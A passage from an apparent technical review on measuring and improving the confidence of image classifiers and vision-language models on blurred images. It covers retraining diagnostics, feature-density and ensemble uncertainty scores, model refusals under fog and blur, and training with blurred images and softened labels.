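2. Choose a σ and blur all three sets in exactly the same way, including the order of resizing and blurring, the treatment of borders and the rounding.
3. Measure the sharp-trained classifier's accuracy on the blurred test images.
4. Train a second classifier of the same design on the blurred training images, with the labels of the sharp originals. Use the blurred validation images to choose its settings.
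5. Measure the blur-trained classifier's accuracy on the same blurred test images.
6. Subtract the accuracy in step 3 from the accuracy in step 5. The sharp-trained classifier lost this much to unfamiliarity.
7. Take the blur-trained classifier's error rate as an upper bound on the Bayes error at this σ.

The next table continues the invented example with ten classes.

| σ (224-pixel image) | Accuracy, sharp-trained | Accuracy, blur-trained | Accuracy regained | Upper bound on Bayes error |
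|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 5% |
| 2 | 80% | 93% | 13 points | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 85% | 35 points | 15% |
| 8 | 25% | 60% | 35 points | 40% |
| 16 | 12% | 30% | 18 points | 70% |

At σ = 4, the sharp-trained classifier's accuracy is 45 points lower than on sharp images, and training on blurred images recovers 35 of those points. Ambiguity can explain at most the other 10. At σ = 8, the loss is 70 points, and training on blurred images recovers only half of it.

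The blur-trained accuracy also helps to interpret the confidence curves. A sharp-trained classifier with 70% confidence at σ = 4 is overconfident by 20 points, but even higher confidence would be justified for a classifier trained on blurred images, which is right 85% of the time. At σ = 16, the blur-trained classifier is right only 30% of the time, so no amount of training would justify the sharp-trained classifier's 78% confidence unless some other classifier could do far better.

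Published results allow a rough version of the same calculation. In the CIFAR-10 test by Cavey and colleagues, training on 32-pixel images blurred at σ = 1 recovered at least 49 of the 56 points of accuracy that the sharp-trained network had lost, and the Bayes error at that σ is below 20%. Such training can also lower entropy, as it did for the network that Vasiljevic and colleagues trained on blurred photographs.

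#### Weaknesses of the diagnostic

A blur-trained classifier's remaining error is only an upper bound on the Bayes error, which is the error due to ambiguity, because the classifier may also have had too few training images or the wrong design. One check is to train it on a quarter, a half and all of the blurred images. If its accuracy at σ = 4 rises from 78% to 82% to 85%, more data would probably raise it further, and the Bayes error is well below 15%. If it rises only from 84.6% to 84.9% to 85.0%, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help much, although a better design still might.

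Comparing accuracy across blur widths provides another check. Suppose a classifier trained at σ = 4 gets 82% right on σ = 4 images, and one trained at σ = 6 gets 84% right on σ = 6 images. Adding a blur of √(6² − 4²), or about 4.5 pixels, turns the first set of images into the second, so at least 84% was possible at σ = 4 too. The lower score at σ = 4 is evidently due to a problem in training.

The bound also depends on the test set. With 10,000 test images, an error rate of 15% is uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points either way. Wrong labels count as errors and make the bound too high. If the test set contains near-copies of training photographs, the classifier may recognise the photograph rather than its subject, which would make the bound too low for new photographs. Choosing the best of many classifiers by their test scores also makes the bound too low.

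Training a new classifier for every σ takes a lot of compute. Training one classifier on a mixture of blur widths, or adapting the sharp-trained one, takes less. Either gives a valid bound, but it may be looser than the bound from separate classifiers.

The diagnostic gives averages, so it can't be used to identify which images are ambiguous. The blur-trained classifier's probabilities can help with this. If the sharp-trained classifier gives cat and dog similar probabilities and the blur-trained one gives cat a probability of 0.98, the image was probably just unfamiliar to the sharp-trained classifier. If both give cat and dog similar probabilities, the image is more likely to be ambiguous. This comparison is useful only if the blur-trained classifier is well calibrated on blurred images that it didn't train on.

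### Detecting unfamiliar images from a network's features

Recognising an unfamiliar image with a single network and no retraining would be more convenient, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this. It defines epistemic uncertainty about an image as a quantity that is high before the network has trained on the image and falls afterwards. The retraining diagnostic is based on the same idea.

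Their method uses the network's features, the list of numbers z that its later layers compute from an image before the last layer turns them into class scores. After training, they calculate the average and spread of the features for each class, and describe each class by a bell-shaped cluster with that centre and spread. The feature density of a new image is

q(z) = Σ_y q(y) · q(z | y)

where q(y) is the share of training images in class y and q(z | y) is the height of that class's cluster at z. A low density means that the features are unlike those of any training image. In that case one shouldn't trust the network's probabilities at all. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax probabilities shows whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

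The test used three kinds of image: ordinary MNIST digits, generated digits from Ambiguous-MNIST, and clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The networks trained on a mixture of the two kinds of digit and had never seen the clothing. Softmax entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, as it should be. For clothing it could take any value, so a threshold on entropy couldn't separate clothing from either kind of digit.

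Feature density separated the clothing from the digits but not the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, whose densities overlapped, so the method also needs softmax entropy. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger parts of the digit collection, feature density rose and softmax entropy stayed about the same, as expected if density reflects unfamiliarity and entropy reflects ambiguity.

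The design of the network mattered a great deal. The separation worked with a modified ResNet-18 but failed with two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, which gave many pictures of clothing the same features as digits. To prevent this, the distance between two images' features has to stay roughly in proportion to the distance between the images:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here f(x) is the features of image x, d is a distance measure, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents different images from having the same features, and the upper limit prevents small changes to an image from changing its features greatly. The ResNet came closer to meeting both limits because it adds each block's input to its output, which preserves differences between images, and because the training method capped how much each layer could stretch those differences.

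A second experiment measured the practical effect of confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity. A network began with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly selected five more for labelling from a pool in which ambiguous digits outnumbered ordinary ones by 60 to 1. When it selected by softmax entropy, it kept picking ambiguous digits, and its accuracy never rose much above 50%. When it selected by low feature density, it reached 70% with 240 labels. Someone who used entropy to choose blurred photographs for labelling could similarly spend most of the budget on images too blurred to identify.

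The clothing test is much easier than telling ambiguous blurred images from unfamiliar ones. A shirt has no correct answer among the ten digits, but a blurred 3 still has one, and it may be unfamiliar, ambiguous or both. Weiss and colleagues' criticisms of Ambiguous-MNIST also apply here.

Results on photographs are mixed. On CIFAR-10, feature density was better than softmax entropy at detecting distorted images, averaged over all types of distortion. On ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues tested it with deliberately difficult photographs of objects outside the thousand classes. In random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph, a ResNet-50's feature density ranked the unfamiliar one as more unusual 59% of the time, compared with 51% for entropy and 50% for guessing. In the 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, feature density was the worst method tested at telling ImageNet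 photographs distorted at level 2 from undistorted ones, scoring 67.5%.

### Whether ambiguity and unfamiliarity scores can be separated

Ensembles offer another way to obtain two numbers. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged probabilities splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Many researchers use the average entropy of networks' predictions as a score for ambiguity and the disagreement between the networks as a score for lack of knowledge. If two networks both give a blurred image even odds of cat and dog, the average entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one network gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, the average entropy is zero and the disagreement is 1 bit. Averaging the two outputs gives even odds in both cases.

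Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether the two scores measure different things by applying the formula to twelve methods that produce several predictions for each image. The rank correlation between the scores was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the formula doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

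They also tested each kind of uncertainty separately. They tested for lack of knowledge by using the scores to detect distorted photographs. The best method measured the distance from the training images' features, but it had an unfair advantage because it had trained on the same distortions at the same severity. The advantage vanished at the next severity level up. They tested for ambiguity by comparing the scores with disagreement among people who labelled ImageNet photographs. Nearly all the methods had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement.

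The distance-based method was almost unrelated to human disagreement, and its correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest combining two specialised scores instead of splitting one. Feature density and softmax entropy are one such pair.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that a high correlation between ambiguity and unfamiliarity scores doesn't prove failure. If the most ambiguous images are also the least familiar, even perfectly accurate scores must be correlated. For example, in a test set that mixes sharp and heavily blurred photographs, the blurred ones are both more ambiguous and less familiar.

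Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated this argument and estimated that the correlation inherent in ImageNet was at most 0.45. But they got that figure by comparing people's disagreement with the networks' own scores for lack of knowledge. Errors in either would lower the result, so the true correlation could be higher. The correlation of 0.78 is therefore suspicious but not conclusive.

A better test is to change one kind of uncertainty at a time. De Jong and colleagues shrank the training set, which gives the network less to learn from without making the test images more ambiguous. In a separate experiment, they shuffled a share of the training labels, making them more random. A good score for ambiguity should respond only to the shuffling, and a good score for lack of knowledge should respond only to the size of the training set.

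For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, disagreement passed the test. Its correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.97 when the training set shrank and only about 0.02 when the labels became more random. Average entropy failed because it responded strongly to both changes. Each correlation comes from four settings and one run, so the exact values are unreliable, but the contrast is large.

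The result was much worse when De Jong and colleagues adapted three copies of a single ImageNet-trained network to CIFAR-10. The copies disagreed very little, and both scores responded strongly to both changes. Classifiers adapted from the same pretrained network are common, and agreement among them doesn't necessarily mean that an image is familiar.

### Whether blur makes labels random or only harder to learn

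De Jong and colleagues left blurred and otherwise corrupted images out of their test because, they argue, it is unclear whether corrupting the training images makes the link between image and label more random or only more complicated. In the first case the extra uncertainty is ambiguity, and in the second it is a lack of knowledge that better training would remove.

Blurring only the test images doesn't separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, because a network may already have learned that blurry images are ambiguous. Ordinary photo collections contain some out-of-focus pictures, so most classifiers trained on sharp images have seen some blur. Entropy may therefore rise with σ because of what the network learned from those pictures, not because the blur is new to it. De Jong and colleagues raise this objection to a test by Kotelevskii and Panov, who assumed that blurring CIFAR images makes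 them unfamiliar but no more ambiguous.

Whether Gaussian blur makes labels ambiguous depends partly on what happens after the blur. Exact blur is reversible, so on its own it only makes the classes harder to learn. If rounding the pixel values then erases the one faint difference between two classes, no classifier can do better than guess between them.

An experimenter can measure the effect of rounding by training one classifier on blurred images stored as decimals and another on the same images after rounding. If the first is much more accurate, rounding has made some images ambiguous. If the two do equally badly, the result is inconclusive, because the first classifier may have failed to learn the faint differences between blurred images.

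More training data can also help distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity. If a blur-trained classifier's error at σ = 8 falls from 40% to 34% when the number of training photographs quadruples, at least 6 percentage points of the original error came from difficulty in learning. An error rate that stops falling is consistent with ambiguity but doesn't prove it.

The diagnostic itself needs checking on images with a known Bayes error, such as the two faint stripe patterns from the worked example, for which the best possible accuracy at σ = 1 is 72%. If a classifier trained on the blurred patterns reaches only 65%, the 7-point gap is a failure to learn, and similar failures are likely on photographs.

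The one-change-at-a-time approach can also be adapted to blur. Adding more blurred images to the training set while keeping σ fixed doesn't change how ambiguous the test images are. The unfamiliarity score should therefore fall while the ambiguity score stays level. Raising σ and retraining at each new width should increase the ambiguity score. The unfamiliarity score should stay roughly level, though a small rise wouldn't be evidence against the score, because heavier blur may also make the classes harder to learn.

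## Testing vision-language models that can state their confidence or decline to answer

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. It works as an image classifier if the question lists the classes, even if nobody trained it for that task. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it can also write how sure it is, or reply that it can't tell what the image shows.

Few experimenters can retrain a vision-language model on blurred images, so the retraining diagnostic is rarely practical. Blur may also not be new to the model, because its huge training set very likely included distorted pictures, as Wang and Nalisnick point out in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025). An ordinary classifier trained on blurred images can still provide an upper bound on the Bayes error.

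### Token probabilities, stated numbers and refusals

A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), Fauzan and Surya label the answer options A to D and use the probability of each letter as the first token to calculate class probabilities. Suppose the letters get 0.45, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which one can score against votes like any classifier's output. The token-based confidence is the highest class probability, 0.5.

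If the model writes out the class name, the name may take several tokens, and researchers usually average their probabilities. Suppose a model gives "golden" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "retriever" 0.98. The whole answer has a probability of 0.49, but the average is 0.74 because the second token is nearly certain once the first is chosen. A token's probability can also be low because the model splits probability between two words for the same animal, such as "dog" and "puppy".

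Stated confidence is a number that the model writes on request, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. Experimenters often rely on it for commercial models whose token probabilities they can't see. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that calibration is the wrong standard for this number because it is more like a witness's statement than a measurement. On this view, stated confidence should respond to anything that undermines the reasons for it. Heavy blur undermines those reasons, so a model that still states 90% when the image is unrecognizable fails by either standard.

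Declining to answer is only a yes-or-no measure of uncertainty, and how often a model declines depends on whether the question offers that option.

### Motion blur and low light

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares token-based and stated confidence in two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model chose among four dishes for each of 100 food photographs. Ferdous distorted the photographs with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution, each at three strengths. The motion blur was a horizontal smear, not a Gaussian blur.

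The table shows accuracy and AUROC for detecting errors (chance is 0.5) on the undistorted photographs and under the strongest motion blur and low light.

| Condition | Qwen2-VL accuracy | AUROC, token-based | AUROC, stated | SmolVLM accuracy | AUROC, token-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99% | 0.92 | 0.49 | 97% | 0.77 |
| Motion blur | 93% | 0.96 | 0.57 | 94% | 0.68 |
| Low light | 22% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 42% | 0.54 |

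Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, even when its accuracy in low light was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. SmolVLM produced a usable confidence number in only one of 15 attempts, so Ferdous tested only its token-based confidence.

For Qwen2-VL, token-based confidence detected errors much better than stated confidence in most conditions, but the evidence is weak. The model made only one mistake on the undistorted photographs and seven under the strongest motion blur. SmolVLM's AUROC of 0.68 under motion blur has a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.94, so it may be no better than chance. The paper's abstract gives Qwen2-VL's token-based AUROC as 0.92 to 0.99, but the full results also include 0.82 and 0.85 under glare and 0.62 in low light.

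Neither kind of confidence was reliable in low light. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points, while its average token-based confidence fell by about 6. Ambiguity can't explain all of the lost accuracy, because SmolVLM got 42% of the dark photographs right.

Temperature scaling made Qwen2-VL's stated confidence less well calibrated in low light. On undistorted photographs, the model's accuracy was higher than its stated confidence, so the fitted temperature was only 0.5. On the dark photographs, this temperature raised a stated confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98, and the calibration error rose from 0.65 to 0.76.

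The motion blur was too weak to make many photographs ambiguous. Qwen2-VL was still 93% accurate at the strongest blur, so the Bayes error for these questions is about 7% or less. The questions were also easy, because the three wrong options were random dishes from a list of 101, and colour alone would often rule them out. Two similar noodle soups would have become hard to tell apart at a much lighter blur. The experiment shows that token-based confidence can flag some errors on recognisable photographs. It does not show whether that confidence falls when blur removes the detail needed to answer.

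### A Gaussian blur of two pixels

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) used Gaussian blur with σ = 2, but the kernel was only 5 pixels wide, which reduced the effective σ to about 1.3 pixels. The photographs came from COCO, where the longer side is usually 640 pixels, so at full size the effective σ was about 0.2% of the image width.

Erol tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M on blurred copies of 100 images that both had classified or described correctly when sharp. Accuracy fell from 100% to 97% for both. Choosing images that both models had got right probably favoured the clearest ones, and three errors each are too few to compare the models.

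In this study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average token-based confidence of 0.999 on sharp images but answered only 55.6% of the questions correctly. The 2,000 questions came from VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs. Erol did not report the model's confidence on the blurred images, but a blur test of this model could find high confidence at every σ simply because its confidence is always high.

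Erol concludes that a confidence this constant can't help separate right answers from wrong ones, but the average alone doesn't show that. If right answers typically had a confidence of 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.998, ranking answers by confidence would still help separate them, and AUROC would reflect this.

SmolVLM2-500M, by contrast, was underconfident when it wrote captions. Erol counted 92% of the captions as correct, but most had confidences between 0.37 and 0.63. A caption can be worded in many ways, which lowers the probability of each word even when the subject is obvious. Having the model choose from lettered options largely avoids this problem.

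### Stated confidence under defocus blur

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three commercial models that newer ones replaced long ago. They posed 36 easy and 29 hard questions about photographs with defocus blur, noise or JPEG compression at five severity levels, and asked the models to state their confidence in each answer.

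On the easy questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy at every blur level, but defocus blur raised the calibration error only slightly. On the hard questions, calibration error rose clearly with blur for all three models. The individual values are rough because there were so few questions, but the direction of change was consistent.

Open questions make a model's confidence hard to compare across blur levels, because the model can give a vaguer answer instead of stating a lower confidence. For example, Claude named the Togetsukyo bridge in Kyoto from a sharp photograph with 90% confidence. At the first three blur levels it answered only "Kyoto", and its confidence fell from 80% to 70%. At level 4 it answered "Lake Como in Italy", and its confidence rose to 75%. At level 5 it answered only "Lake", with 60% confidence.

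GPT-4V refused to answer questions about blurred photographs more often than the other two models, and it had the lowest calibration error. Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals from the accuracy and calibration figures, which can make a model look better calibrated even if its stated confidence stays the same. Suppose a model answers 30 questions with confidence 0.8 and gets 15 right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If it had refused ten of the questions it got wrong, it would have been right on 15 of 20 and overconfident by only 5 points.

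### Offering an "unknown" answer

To study refusals, Wang and Nalisnick asked several models to sort 1,000 ImageNet photographs into the CIFAR-10 classes. The photographs were distorted by noise, defocus blur or other corruptions. In one version of the prompt, the model could answer "unknown" if an image was very ambiguous.

Without that sentence, accuracy fell as the distortion got stronger. With it, the models declined more and more images, and their accuracy on the rest was nearly perfect in several settings, including some with blur. Two of the older models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2, hardly ever declined when told to give only the answer, but started to when the prompt made them describe the image first.

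A model can easily achieve high accuracy on the images it answers by declining too often. In another test, Wang and Nalisnick asked models to sort heart traces into normal and abnormal and to reject random line drawings. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 drawings, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, so it must also have rejected almost 900 of the 1,000 real traces.

The "unknown" option also barely helped on the one set of images with human votes, 5,000 photographs of galaxies that Wang and Nalisnick sorted by how far volunteers agreed on their shape. Accuracy fell as agreement fell, but the models' confidence stayed flat. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models know too little about galaxies to recognise an ambiguous one. Ambiguity may be easier to recognise in blurred photographs of cats and dogs, but good results on ImageNet evidently don't guarantee that a model will decline to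 classify images that people disagree about.

A model may also fail to decline even when its internal activity contains the information that it should. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of videos that differed by one small change, which made the outcome impossible to determine in one of them. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could separate the two kinds of video with an AUROC of up to 0.91, yet the models rarely declined to answer. A model gets credit only if it answers the determinable version correctly and declines the other, so a model that always declines gets none. A sharp photograph and its unrecognisable blurred copy would make a similar pair.

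### A fog test to copy for blur

The best design to adapt is Fauzan and Surya's, which simulates fog and clear ocean water but does not test Gaussian blur. The simulation also leaves out the blurring that real fog and water cause. Simulated fog reduces the contrast of fine and coarse detail at the same distance equally, whereas Gaussian blur removes fine detail first, so the results can't be converted into values of σ.

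They took 1,000 photographs, marked one object in each with a red box, and asked five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters to identify it from four options. They tested eight levels of visibility, each half the previous one, from 250 metres down to 1.95 metres. At every level they recorded accuracy, token-based confidence and stated confidence, then repeated the question with an added option to decline. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-VL-2B in fog.

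| Visibility | Accuracy | Token-based confidence | Stated confidence | Declined, "too unclear" | Declined, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |

At 7.8 metres, the model's two confidences suggest an accuracy above 80%, but the model declined 85% of the questions when the option to decline read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". It declined far fewer when the option read "I don't know". Two of the other models declined about as often with either wording. SmolVLM2-2.2B chose the "too unclear" option on 96% of the sharp photographs, so that option was useless for testing it.

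To compare these curves, Fauzan and Surya find where each signal is halfway between its value on sharp photographs and its expected value when nothing is visible. For accuracy and confidence that value is chance, and for declining it is 100%. The blind-spot width is

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

where V_acc is the halfway visibility for accuracy and V_aware is the halfway visibility for confidence or declining. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy was halfway at 12.4 metres. Its token-based confidence never got halfway, so W is at least log₁₀(12.4/1.95), or 0.80. For declining with the "too unclear" option, W was −0.06, which means that declining rose slightly before accuracy fell.

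The bound of 0.80 understates the problem. The same model still had a token-based confidence of 0.82 on a plain grey image, so no amount of fog would have lowered its confidence to the halfway point.

The AUROC of this model's token-based confidence fell from 0.98 at 62.5 metres to 0.53 at 1.95 metres, which is expected when every answer is a guess. The problem is that the model's confidence averaged 0.81 when its accuracy was only 25%.

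Fauzan and Surya told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear, but this didn't help. Its average stated confidence at 1.95 metres was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary request. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did better. Its stated confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.61, while its token-based confidence stayed at 0.84. The reverse seems to hold in an older family of models. Fauzan and Surya cite a follow-up by Ferdous, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), in which larger models had better token-based confidence but their stated confidence remained weak.

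Yes-or-no questions worked badly. In thick fog, most of the models answered "no" almost every time they were asked whether the boxed object was, for example, a bus. These answers were right half the time, but the models gave them with near-total confidence and seldom declined to answer.

### What a sound blur test needs

Blur widths should run from zero to a level at which people also fail, because milder tests can miss the range where accuracy falls. In Fauzan and Surya's study, all five fog levels of ImageNet-C left accuracy within 5 percentage points of its value on sharp images. *VLM-RobustBench*, which applies 49 types of distortion to 15 models, reports that severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. On images 448 pixels wide, eight blur widths, doubling from σ = 0.5 to σ = 64, should be enough, since people were close to guessing on greyscale photographs at a blur equivalent to σ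 = 30 at this size.

A blur "radius" means σ in some software and how far the kernel extends in others, so it is not a substitute for σ. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), for example, compares sharp photographs with copies blurred with a Gaussian radius of 30.

Each question should list lettered classes in a random order, including classes that are easily confused under blur. The model should answer each question once without an option to decline and once with "I cannot tell" as an option, preferably in two wordings. The forced answers give a probability for every class. They also show whether declining made sense. If the model's forced answers are right for 80% of the images it declined, it declines too readily.

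The prompt should specify the penalty for a wrong answer, because how often the model should decline depends on it. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero, the model should answer whenever its top class has a probability above 0.5. It should answer "cat" for an image that is 60% likely to be a cat and 40% likely to be a dog, and decline when an image fits four classes equally well.

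People should see the same blurred images with the same options and the same scoring. Fauzan and Surya had no human participants, so nobody knows at which fog level people would have started to decline. Sharp images reveal models that decline everything, and a plain grey image gives each model's confidence when there is nothing to see. For blur, the blind-spot width becomes

W = log₁₀(σ_aware / σ_acc)

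because a larger σ means a worse image. If accuracy is halfway to chance at σ = 8 and confidence only at σ = 20, W is 0.40. An ideal model's confidence has a W of zero, but so does that of a model whose confidence is too low throughout and falls at the same σ as its accuracy, so the full curves belong in the results as well.

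## Improving a classifier that fails the test

A classifier can fail a blur test by misclassifying images that are still recognisable, or by being too confident about images too blurred to recognise. If a second classifier trained on blurred images does much better at the same σ, the first is failing because it is unfamiliar with blur, and the remedy is to train it on blurred images. If confidence still exceeds accuracy after that training, softer training labels may help. Someone who can't retrain the classifier can only adjust its output probabilities.

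With enough blurred photographs, blur training should in principle also correct overconfidence. Inherited labels are in effect random draws from the correct label distributions, so a network that minimises log loss would learn to give cat and dog equal probability for a smudge that comes from cats as often as from dogs. But a network that sees the same photographs many times can memorise that a particular smudge is a cat, which makes it overconfident about new smudges. A typical warning sign is log loss that keeps falling on the blurred training images while it rises on blurred validation images.

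### Training on blurred images

Vasiljevic and colleagues took the VGG-16 network they had tested on blurred ImageNet photographs and trained it for three more passes through the ImageNet training set. The main version used an equal mix of sharp images and images with defocus blur of radius 2, 4, 6 or 8 pixels. Another used 20% sharp images and 80% images with simulated camera shake, and a third used only images with defocus blur of radius 8 pixels. The table shows top-5 accuracy, with blur sizes for images whose shorter side is 384 pixels.

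| Test images | Sharp-trained | Trained on sharp and defocus | Trained on sharp and camera shake | Trained on radius 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 67.0% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Horizontal smear, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

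Training on the defocus mixture recovered 26 of the 30 points that the sharp-trained network had lost at radius 8, and lowered accuracy on sharp photographs by only 0.3 points. Training on radius 8 alone gained another 1.4 points at that radius but made the network unusable on sharp images.

The network trained on sharp images was apparently not overconfident. At radius 8, its average predictive entropy was 3.80 and its average cross-entropy was 3.87. If Vasiljevic and colleagues calculated the cross-entropy against the correct labels, as is usual, the network was about as uncertain as its accuracy warranted, because the two averages are equal for an ideal classifier. After training on the defocus mixture, they fell to 1.66 and 1.68. The network became more accurate, and its certainty increased to match, which is the desired result when a classifier fails because it was not trained on blurred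 images.

Sharpening the images first is an alternative to retraining. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested this on ten validation photographs per class, using a leading deblurring method of the time and giving it the exact shape of the blur. The network trained on sharp images scored 87.0% on the sharpened photographs, almost the same as the 87.2% that the network trained on the defocus mixture scored on the blurred ones. But sharpening took about four minutes per photograph, and in ordinary use nobody knows the exact shape of the blur.

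A classifier's accuracy on blurred images depends heavily on how sharp and blurred images are combined in training. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet from scratch on 40,517 photographs, each 224 pixels wide, from 16 everyday classes. A network trained only on images blurred at σ = 4 worked only near that blur width. A network trained on blurred images that gradually became sharper recognised blurred images little better than one trained on sharp images. Blurring a random half of the images throughout training worked much better and kept the network accurate over a wide range of blur widths. The range was narrower when they trained on ImageNet's thousand classes.

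Yoshihara and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn about blur from some classes and apply it to others. When they left the blurred images of one class out of training, the network recognised 19% of the blurred test images in that class, compared with 78% for the other classes. When they left out the blurred images of eight classes, accuracy on those classes was 5%, slightly worse than guessing. The network had probably learned that a blurred image always belonged to one of the other eight. A training set should therefore contain the same mixture of blur widths in every class, so that the network can't use blur as a clue to the label.

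*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (Jang and Tong, 2024) compared two mixtures of blur levels on eight network designs, all trained from scratch on greyscale ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide. The strong mixture used σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 equally often. The weak mixture approximated how often people's eyes are out of focus in daily life, so 69% of its images were sharp and fewer than 1% had σ of 4 or more.

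Accuracy improved significantly on 14 of the 19 ImageNet-C distortions tested. Networks trained on the strong mixture did much better than those trained on sharp images on every type of blur, and also on random pixel noise, which was absent from their training. The strong mixture didn't help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast. This makes sense because fog weakens coarse and fine detail alike, so learning to rely on coarse detail helps little.

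### Whether blur training makes networks more like people

Published results conflict on this question, partly because researchers used different amounts of blur and partly because they measured different kinds of likeness.

Yoshihara and colleagues collected 6,817 answers from 170 crowd workers. As blur increased, the accuracy of the network trained on the half-blurred mixture fell much as people's did. But the network did much worse than people on images that kept only fine detail and, unlike people, it couldn't use an object's overall layout when grey squares covered alternate parts of the picture.

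The studies conflict most clearly on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bottle covered in clock faces. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, among those that name either the shape or the texture. People mostly name the shape, while networks trained on sharp images mostly name the texture. Yoshihara and colleagues found that blur training raised shape bias only slightly. Jang and Tong found a similarly small rise with their weak mixture, but networks trained on their strong mixture chose the shape more than 60% of the time, which was still less often than people did.

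The difference is most likely due to the strength of the blur. Yoshihara and colleagues never blurred their training images beyond σ = 4, whereas a fifth of the images in the strong mixture had σ = 8, which removes most texture and leaves little except shape to learn from. Variety in blur width can't explain the difference, because Yoshihara and colleagues also tried random widths from 0 to 4 and got the same results as before. The two experiments also differed in the number of classes, the number of photographs and the use of colour, so a proper test would train the same network separately on each mixture and keep everything else unchanged.

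Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, compared people's and networks' blur and noise thresholds for each of 800 photographs from 16 ImageNet categories, with 20 people in each condition. Each image started out extremely blurred or noisy and gradually became clearer, and a person's threshold was the level at which they identified the category. For AlexNet and VGG-19, the threshold was the highest level at which the network still classified the image correctly.

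Blur training gave the broadest robustness, with gains on both blur and noise. But the thresholds of noise-trained networks correlated best with people's, followed by those of blur-trained and then sharp-trained networks. The published abstract doesn't give the correlations, so the size of the differences is unknown. This result weakens Jang and Tong's suggestion that blur has a primary role in making human vision robust. It doesn't contradict their findings, because they compared blur-trained networks only with sharp-trained ones.

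The gradual method may also have affected people's thresholds. Someone who decides early that a smudge is a dog may stick with that answer even after the image is clear enough to show a bear. A network classifies each version separately, so its earlier guesses don't affect its later ones.

None of these comparisons uses the networks' confidence, so the experimenter still has to measure that separately on blurred images.

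### Labels that soften as the image degrades

If a blur-trained network is still overconfident, one option is to change the labels it learns from. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* does this for cropping, in which the program shifts the frame so that part of the photograph falls outside it. Let v be the share of the photograph still visible. The original class gets a target probability of

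p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)ᵏ

and the other classes share the remainder equally. Here p_min is the accuracy of guessing and k sets the shape of the curve. With k = 2 and 100 classes, the target is 0.96 when 80% of the photograph is visible, 0.75 at 50%, 0.37 at 20% and 0.01 when nothing is left. The curve stays high at first and then drops quickly, roughly as human accuracy does when something covers more and more of an object.

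On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary mild cropping had an error rate of 20.8%. Much heavier cropping with unchanged labels raised the error by about 2 percentage points. Heavy cropping with softened labels lowered it by about 2 points, and giving the most heavily cropped images less weight in training increased the reduction to 2.5 points.

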